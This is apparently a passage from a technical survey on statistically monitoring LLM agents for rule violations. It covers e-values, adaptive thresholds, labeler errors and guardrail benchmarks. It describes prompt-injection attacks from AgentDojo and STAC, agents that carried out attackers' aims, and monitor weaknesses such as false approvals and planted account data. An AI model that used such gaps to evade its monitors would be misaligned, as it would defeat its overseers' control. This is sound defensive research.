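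An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose average is at most 1 if a given hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the conversation is clean. If it is, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1/20, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. The likelihood ratios of the shop's labeler are e-values because, for a clean message, the ratio is 90 with probability 1% and about 0.1 with probability 99%, which gives an average of 1.

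Multiplying e-values works like a series of fair bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets at each message that the conversation isn't clean. If it is clean, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and Ville's inequality (1939) limits the probability of *ever* reaching 1/*α* dollars to at most *α*. A monitor that raises an alarm at $20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how long the conversation lasts or when somebody stops it. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that p-values, the more familiar measure of evidence, usually need corrections when researchers combine them in this way.

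This protection makes it harder to detect an event that happens only once. Suppose a 50-message conversation contains at most one disclosure, which is equally likely to be in any message. The right e-value is the average of the 50 likelihood ratios, counting 1 for each message that hasn't arrived. A positive label adds only about 1.8, so it takes at least 11 positive labels to reach 20. Like a *k*-of-*n* rule, the test works better for violations that leave signs in many messages.

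Sadhuka and colleagues built e-valuator for a problem of this type, predicting during an agent's run whether it will fail. After each step *t*, a "verifier" model gives the run a score. E-valuator calculates

*Mₜ* = (probability of the scores so far in failed runs) / (probability of the same scores in successful runs)

Because *Mₜ* uses the probability of the whole sequence, the scores need not be independent. If the probabilities are exact, the bound from Ville's inequality holds at any stopping time, and no other e-value grows faster on average, on a logarithmic scale, in runs that fail.

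Nobody knows these probabilities, so E-valuator estimates the ratio at each step with a simple classifier. Estimation errors can break the bound. E-valuator therefore replaces the threshold 1/*α* with one computed from a separate calibration set, by applying the stricter method above to the highest *Mₜ* in each successful run. The new bound still covers alarms at any step, but only for runs like those in the calibration set.

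The researchers compared e-valuator with four other methods on six collections of questions and problems. The table shows e-valuator and three of the others on HotpotQA, which contains questions that require several facts, with a limit of 40% on false alarms:

| Method | False alarms on successful runs | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, threshold 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a version of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
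| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The last two methods both stayed within the limit, but e-valuator caught more than twice as many failures.

Schirmer and colleagues found a smaller difference. On the math solutions, e-valuator caught about as many errors as a single threshold with the same kind of guarantee. It caught more on the red-team conversations and fewer on FineHarm. A version that relied on Ville's inequality with estimated ratios exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions.

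The two studies differ on which method raised alarms sooner. In the tests by Schirmer and colleagues, single thresholds raised correct alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong math solution. Sadhuka and colleagues found that, with a 30% limit, e-valuator stopped failed math runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. The studies used different models and verifiers. Schirmer and colleagues also averaged only over the errors each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches a difficult error late can have a slower average than one that misses it.

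Schirmer and colleagues also write that e-valuator can't limit missed detections. Sadhuka and colleagues note that it can if the user swaps the two hypotheses, although they didn't test this.

### Thresholds that adapt to changed conditions

If customers or the agent change, the old calibration conversations may no longer be representative. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by making the method more cautious after each error and less cautious after each success. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study a version that adjusts the threshold *q* directly:

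*qₜ₊₁* = *qₜ* + *η*(*eₜ* − *α*)

For the shop, *eₜ* is 1 if clean conversation *t* caused a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and *η* is the step size. With *α* = 5% and *η* = 0.01, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0095 and a clean conversation without one lowers it by 0.0005, so it takes 19 such conversations to reverse the increase from one false alarm.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the threshold can't move far outside this range. Above 1 there are no false alarms and it falls, while below 0 every conversation causes one and it rises. The upward and downward steps must almost cancel out, so after *T* clean conversations

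|share with a false alarm − *α*| ≤ (1 + *η*) / (*ηT*)

This bound holds for any series of conversations, even if customers' behavior changes completely. But with *η* = 0.01, it takes 10,100 conversations for the bound to come within one percentage point of the target.

The method also works only if the shop later learns whether each conversation contained a violation. The shop could therefore use it to limit false alarms but not missed violations, because it never discovers most of those.

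Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, applied the method to simulated cars. Their monitor predicts how close the car will come to an obstacle in the next five steps and raises an alarm if the distance, minus a safety margin, is too small. Five steps later it learns the true distance and adjusts the margin. A further version also retrained the predictor on its largest errors. The table gives the share of collisions predicted, followed by the share of alarms that were correct:

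| Conditions | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car in a hallway, as in training | 66%, 68% | 90%, 56% | not tested |
| Same car, five laser readings missing | 56%, 85% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Same car, strong noise in the readings | 90%, 79% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Race car with five others instead of one | 90%, 67% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

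Adapting the margin usually caught more collisions but also raised more false alarms. When readings were missing, it caught no more collisions until the researchers retrained the predictor. They also assumed that the monitor receives the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, so the experiment doesn't cover labeling errors.

The long-run bound limits the total number of errors but not when they occur. Errors can cluster where they do the most harm, and the cars in these tests did become less safe at sharp corners. A useless monitor can also satisfy the bound. If the shop's monitor ignored the text and flagged 5% of conversations at random, its long-run false alarm rate would exactly match the target. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) gives a similar example.

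Forcing the total number of false alarms to match the target too closely can make a monitor worse. With a perfect threshold, 10,000 clean conversations would cause 500 false alarms on average, but the number would typically vary by about 22 by chance. A method that allows less variation must keep moving the threshold away from its best value to offset chance. Gui and colleagues prove that a method can handle arbitrary changes without this loss of performance, up to a constant factor, only if it lets the total deviate from the target by an amount that grows at least as fast as √*T*.

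### When the guarantees fail

A fixed threshold relies on new conversations resembling the calibration set, including in length. If the shop calibrated for 5% false alarms on conversations of 50 messages and conversations later grew to 100, the false alarm rate would rise to 9.8%, assuming errors are independent.

A guarantee can fail when the calibration and test sets contain different tasks, as they did in Gao's AgentDojo test. From 100 calibration cases, Gao chose thresholds to keep false alarms below 10% with 95% confidence. On the test cases, the main monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. If the two sets had been alike, even the 18.7% rate would have had only about a 0.2% chance of occurring. A similar risk applies to robot monitors. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that its bound assumes exchangeable runs, although tasks that are new to the robot can't be in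 the calibration set.

The bound applies only to the average false alarm rate, so the rate can also be much higher in one language than in another. If one conversation in ten is in Malay, a false alarm rate of 5% could consist of 1% in English and 41% in Malay. The shop can set a separate threshold for each language, but then each language needs enough clean conversations of its own. On AgentDojo, one monitor's overall false alarm rate was 2.7% at the 5% setting, but both of its false alarms came from the 14 cases that involved the messaging app Slack.

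The shop also can't check the guarantee just by watching the monitor. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that the error rate in such a guarantee depends on true labels, which a running system doesn't have. The shop can easily observe the share of conversations that raise an alarm, but that isn't the error rate.

Finally, the calibration labels may be wrong. Random mistakes seem to make monitors too cautious rather than unsafe. In a test of image descriptions, *IntroConformal* (2026) randomly reversed 15% of the calibration labels. The true error rate fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, but the system declined to answer 77% of the time, up from 25%. *SCOPE* (2026) found the same pattern for LLM judges.

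Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, and they are likely if another language model supplies the labels. The guarantee then limits disagreement with that model. In the math tests by Schirmer and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini graded the answers, but it could compare them with reference solutions, which the shop would not have. Suppose the labeling model misses 20% of disclosures, and the shop's labeler gives low scores to the same ones. A threshold that misses 10% of the disclosures the model found would miss 28% of all disclosures. Checking the threshold against more labels from the same model would still show a miss rate of 10%.

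## Experiments on LLM agents monitored through classified events

The shop's monitor needs an LLM to recognize events, and that LLM might also be able to apply the rules. Alamdari and colleagues tested both designs on logs of LLM agents. In the first, an LLM labels the events and TRAC applies the rules. In the second, an LLM judge reads the whole log and the rules in plain English, then lists the violations.

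### A labeler with a monitor, or a judge of the whole log

The logs came from three simulated environments:

| Environment | Agent's task | Number of rules | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages by truck | 27 | Deliver package 2 before package 1 |
| TextWorld | Cook a meal in a text game | 4 | After taking an item, examine it in the next step |
| ScienceWorld | Use a thermometer in a simulated house | 5 | Measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box |

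The agents were given the rules but sometimes broke them. The researchers wrote programs that labeled every event correctly from the simulator's state. They ran TRAC with Reset on these labels to get reference verdicts, then compared each method's verdicts with them over 40 runs.

TRAC with an LLM labeler had the highest F1 score in all three environments. Even with small models as labelers, TRAC beat Gemini 2.5 Pro judging the whole log, although Gemini costs far more to run.

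The six labelers ranged from Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In ScienceWorld, all of them labeled 98% or 99% of propositions correctly. In TextWorld, Qwen reached 87% and the others 98% or 99%. In the logistics task, all six were between 77% and 79%. TRAC still gave better verdicts than the judges in that task, even though more than one label in five was wrong. This may be due more to weak judges than to a strong monitor.

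A separate experiment tested the predictive version of TRAC, which looked for violations up to three steps ahead. It could intervene by sampling new outputs, adding reminders, or taking the next action from a copy of the model that was told only to follow the rules. For every model and environment, at least one kind of intervention reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

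### What accuracy and F1 leave out

Most events are absent at most steps, so labelers with the same high accuracy can have very different miss and false positive rates. If one proposition in 20 is true, a labeler that misses 40% of events but has no false positives is 98% accurate. A labeler that catches every event but has a false positive rate of 2.1% is also 98% accurate.

TextWorld has the rule "do not drop things", which works like Rule A. With the first labeler, the monitor would miss 40% of logs that contain a single drop and raise no false alarms. With the second, it would miss none but raise a false alarm on 47% of clean 30-step logs, if errors are independent. Alamdari and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

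The logistics figure is even harder to interpret. If fewer than 21% of the propositions were true, a program that always answered "no" would have been more accurate than all six models. The models' nearly identical scores also suggest that their errors share a cause, such as the prompt. The prompt had the models judge whether an action satisfied a proposition, but whether a space in the truck is free depends on earlier actions, which even a stronger model can't infer from the current action alone.

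The F1 scores count correct "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts together. Suppose a set of logs should produce 90 "satisfied" and 10 "violated" verdicts. A monitor that gets all 90 right, misses half of the violations and makes no other mistakes has an F1 score of 0.97, so the shop would need the two verdict errors reported separately.

### Judges with correct labels

Alamdari and colleagues also gave some judges the correct labels for every step, with instructions to treat them as correct. This didn't reliably improve the judges' F1 scores, so failing to recognize events can't have been their only problem.

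The reference verdicts follow TRAC's convention of restarting a rule after each settled verdict, so a judge that read a rule differently after the first violation could lose points. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking only whether a complete trace obeyed a rule. Each step was a short sentence about an animal, a shape, a color and a number, so recognizing events was trivial. Half of the traces obeyed the rule, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

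The simple rule was "*A* happens, and *B* happens at some later step", or ◇(*A* ∧ ○◇*B*). Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart and did little better than guessing at longer distances, while frontier models stayed accurate. With a complex rule that allowed 16 different sequences of events, frontier models also became less accurate as the distance grew toward 1,000 steps. Checking up to 20 rules at once, or describing more objects at each step, caused similar declines. Wording the rule more precisely or adding the LTL formula didn't reliably help.

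The models named in the study date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may follow long logs better, and a model that can run code could run a monitor instead.

These results support splitting the work even when labels are imperfect. A judge can misread an event or misapply the rule, but a correctly programmed monitor errs only when its labels are wrong. The drawback is that an ordinary monitor accepts every label it receives, whereas a judge that sees the whole conversation could dismiss an implausible event.

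### Rules about tool calls

Agent-C, which achieved perfect conformance on τ-bench, needs no learned labeler because its events are exact. Kamath and colleagues also compared it with other guardrails. With open-weight models as agents, the average share of runs that conformed to policy was:

| Guardrail | Conforming runs |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
| DynaGuard, an LLM that checks the agent's output against the policy | 73.8% |
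| AgentSpec, a rule language for agent actions | 82.3% |
| Agent-C | 100% |

AgentSpec also checks actions with explicit rules, but Kamath and colleagues point out that such systems can't express conditions on the data behind the tools, so exact events aren't sufficient by themselves. For example, one policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Agent-C enforces it by looking up how the customer paid, which the earlier tool calls may not show.

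Strict checks didn't make the agents less useful. With them, an agent using Qwen3-32B completed 53.3% of the retail tasks while following the policy, compared with 25.5% without a guardrail and 9.6% with DynaGuard.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a similar system, ContrAgent. Its rules are contracts, each with an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. The researchers tested it on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields with written procedures. Some tasks are allowed and others are forbidden:

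| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second LLM blocked almost all forbidden actions, but also most allowed ones. Agents under its supervision completed 68% of allowed tasks when the procedure had one or two conditions and 6% when it had ten or more. This drop is consistent with each additional check adding another chance of a false alarm, although longer procedures are also harder to judge.

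### Rules that tool calls can't express

Some rules, such as Rule A, concern what the agent writes. In recorded attacks from AgentDojo, ContrAgent cut the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% by blocking actions whose target, such as an email address, came from a tool's output and wasn't legitimate for the task. Of the attacks it missed, 18% used tool calls with legitimate values and 82% involved no malicious tool call. In some of the 82%, the agent did what the attacker wanted in its written reply.

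Two studies got very different results on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labeled safe or unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. They concluded that most of the unsafe cases depend on the meaning of the text, which can't be assessed by checking tool calls. ContrAgent detected 87.0% of unsafe records with a precision of 97.0%, which implies false alarms on about 3% of safe ones.

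The rules probably explain much of the difference. Kekatos and colleagues used five general rules and classified actions by keywords in their names. ContrAgent's researchers wrote contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, and their system can also search the agent's messages for text patterns. Such patterns can work well on a known collection, but the result doesn't show how well they would work on other conversations. The researchers describe the records their system missed as semantic.

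### When a false approval silences the monitor

Kekatos and colleagues used five rules that required approval before an agent deleted data, disabled protection, moved money, sent information out, or changed a device or setting. When they replayed GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 runs without an attack. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because ordinary banking also involves moving money.

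They also replayed STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which each step but the last looks harmless. The rules flagged 347, or 71.8%. Four monitors flagged the same 347: the researchers' own, MonPoly, MonPoly's formally verified version, and an independent tool called DejaVu. This is good evidence that the monitors applied the rules correctly, but all four received the same labels, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels were right.

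A simple keyword search labeled the events, and its mistakes lowered detection on real logs. The keywords for approvals included "ack", short for "acknowledge". These letters also appear in "slack", so the search labeled 595 calls that added or removed Slack users as approvals. Each false approval silenced all later alarms in its run, as an invented verification does under Rule B. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

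Another keyword, "transaction", matched tools that only list past payments, so looking at an account counted as moving money. Correcting this reduced false alarms from 32.5% to 29.3% of harmless runs.

The researchers then compared the corrected labels with 54 tool names that they had classified by hand. The keywords had a precision of 90% and a recall of 84%. Using the hand-made labels raised detection on AgentDojo to 79.9% but also raised false alarms to 43.9%. These labels identified more of the risky actions, but the logs contained no approvals to show which actions were legitimate.

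### Why the approvals were missing

AgentDojo has no approvals because the user sends only one message, at the start. In STAC, the user can reply, but only three of the 483 attacks contain an approval before the harmful step. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose agents must ask before changing anything, and found that the user gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of them.

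However, none of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval. Approvals appear only in the chat, so a monitor would still need a labeler to find them.

The lack of timestamps also makes it impossible to check rules with time limits. Using logs they wrote themselves, the researchers showed that MonPoly could allow a data export 12 hours after consent and flag the same export after 48 hours.

### Correcting and corrupting labels on purpose

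ContrAgent measured the effect of its most influential label, which records whether the requested action succeeded, on 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs. Replacing the label with the correct value and running the monitor again raised the share of unsafe runs it caught only from 75.1% to 75.4%.

Most of the missed runs therefore had another cause, which the researchers identify as gaps in the rule set. This result applies to labels read directly from tool calls. A similar test with an LLM labeler could turn out very differently.

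In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) deliberately introduced a wrong label. His system, AgenticRV, lets several kinds of monitor check the same agent. In his example, the agent repairs a computer system and then sends out a report. A temporal monitor requires a recent approval and backup before the repair, and blocks any report labeled as containing a secret. A second monitor checks the report's destination and searches the report's contents for a marker that identifies a secret key.

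In one scripted run, Ferrando labeled a report containing a secret as harmless. The temporal monitor let the report through, but the second monitor caught it. Across seven scripts with a total of six unsafe and 28 safe requests, each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. The two together blocked all six because the second monitor used different information. They blocked none of the safe requests.

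Labels can also be correct but omit information the rule depends on. In a second test, a report required approval for the same incident. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers, the monitor could not distinguish approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B from an approved report on A, so it allowed the report on B. When he hid the approvals instead, the monitor blocked both legitimate reports.

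Ferrando proves the general condition. Let *obs*(*τ*) be what the monitor receives from trace *τ*, and *b*(*τ*) the correct answer. A monitor that is always right can exist only if, for all possible traces *τ* and *τ*′,

*obs*(*τ*) = *obs*(*τ*′) implies *b*(*τ*) = *b*(*τ*′)

Rule B fails this condition if a conversation can involve two customer accounts. The label *v* doesn't record whose identity the agent verified, so verification for one account would permit a refund on the other. The shop would need a separate verification event for each account.

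Leaving out steps can cause errors too. If the shop requires a verification within the last ten messages but doesn't pass greetings and small talk to the monitor, the monitor will treat an old verification as more recent than it is.

### Which errors the studies measured

| Study | Source of the labels | Errors per label | Errors per run or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alamdari and colleagues | LLMs | Overall accuracy only | F1 only |
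| Kamath and colleagues | Tool calls and stored data | Not applicable, because events are exact | Share of runs that conform |
| Kekatos and colleagues | Keywords in tool names | Precision and recall on 54 tool names | Detection and false alarms |
| *Symbolic Temporal Supervision* | Tool calls and text patterns | Effect of correcting one label | Detection and false alarms |
| Ferrando | Application code | None, but one label deliberately wrong | Counts from scripted runs |

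None of the five measured an LLM labeler's false positive and miss rates together with the false alarms and missed violations those errors caused. The formulas for the shop's monitor therefore still lack a direct test with an LLM labeler.

TRAC's experiments would be a good place to start because their public code includes exact labels for every step. Researchers could calculate a confusion matrix for each proposition, use the matrices to predict verdict errors, and compare the predictions with the actual errors. Any gap would show how much linked errors matter in practice.

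### Replacing judged events with recorded ones

Even without better labelers, a shop can redesign its service so that more events leave an exact record, such as a tool call, log entry or signed approval. For example, verifying customers with a code sent to their phone would remove the 17.4% of missed violations and 8.3% of false alarms that labeling mistakes cause under Rule B.

The record must come from a source that the agent and outsiders can't easily imitate. An agent's statement that it has verified someone is not evidence that it did. Kekatos and colleagues faced this problem with a rule that flagged payments to unknown recipients. The naive version accepted any recipient listed in what looked like account data, so a planted line could defeat it. The improved version accepted only recipients found in answers to lookups that the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines defeated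 this version, and it flagged just as many attacks and harmless runs as before. It would still fail if an attacker could forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it.

Kekatos and colleagues also recommend tying each approval to the exact recipient and amount, so that permission for a small refund doesn't cover a large one. They propose logging twelve facts about each event, including the time, the session, the approval's number, the source of the data, and the state of the system before and after the action.

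Extra records can make a rule more selective even without approvals. Flagging only payments to unknown recipients, instead of all payments, lowered alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24% and detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. The drop in alarms was measured on only 25 harmless runs with one model. Across 700 harmless runs with many models, the narrower rule removed 75 alarms and added none.

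Only part of Rule A can be made exact. The shop's software could record every address and phone number the agent looks up, and block any message that repeats one from another customer's account. ContrAgent's check for untrusted values works similarly. It finds values that the agent copies or embeds in a longer string, but not information it has reworded.

Suppose such a check catches 80% of disclosures without false positives, and the LLM labeler looks for the rest. The shop could then use the strict threshold that limits false alarms to 1% of clean conversations. At that threshold, the labeler alone would miss 46.8% of conversations with one disclosure. The two checks together would miss 9.4% if the labeler were equally good at finding reworded disclosures. These are probably harder to find, but even if the labeler missed them all, the two checks would miss 20%.
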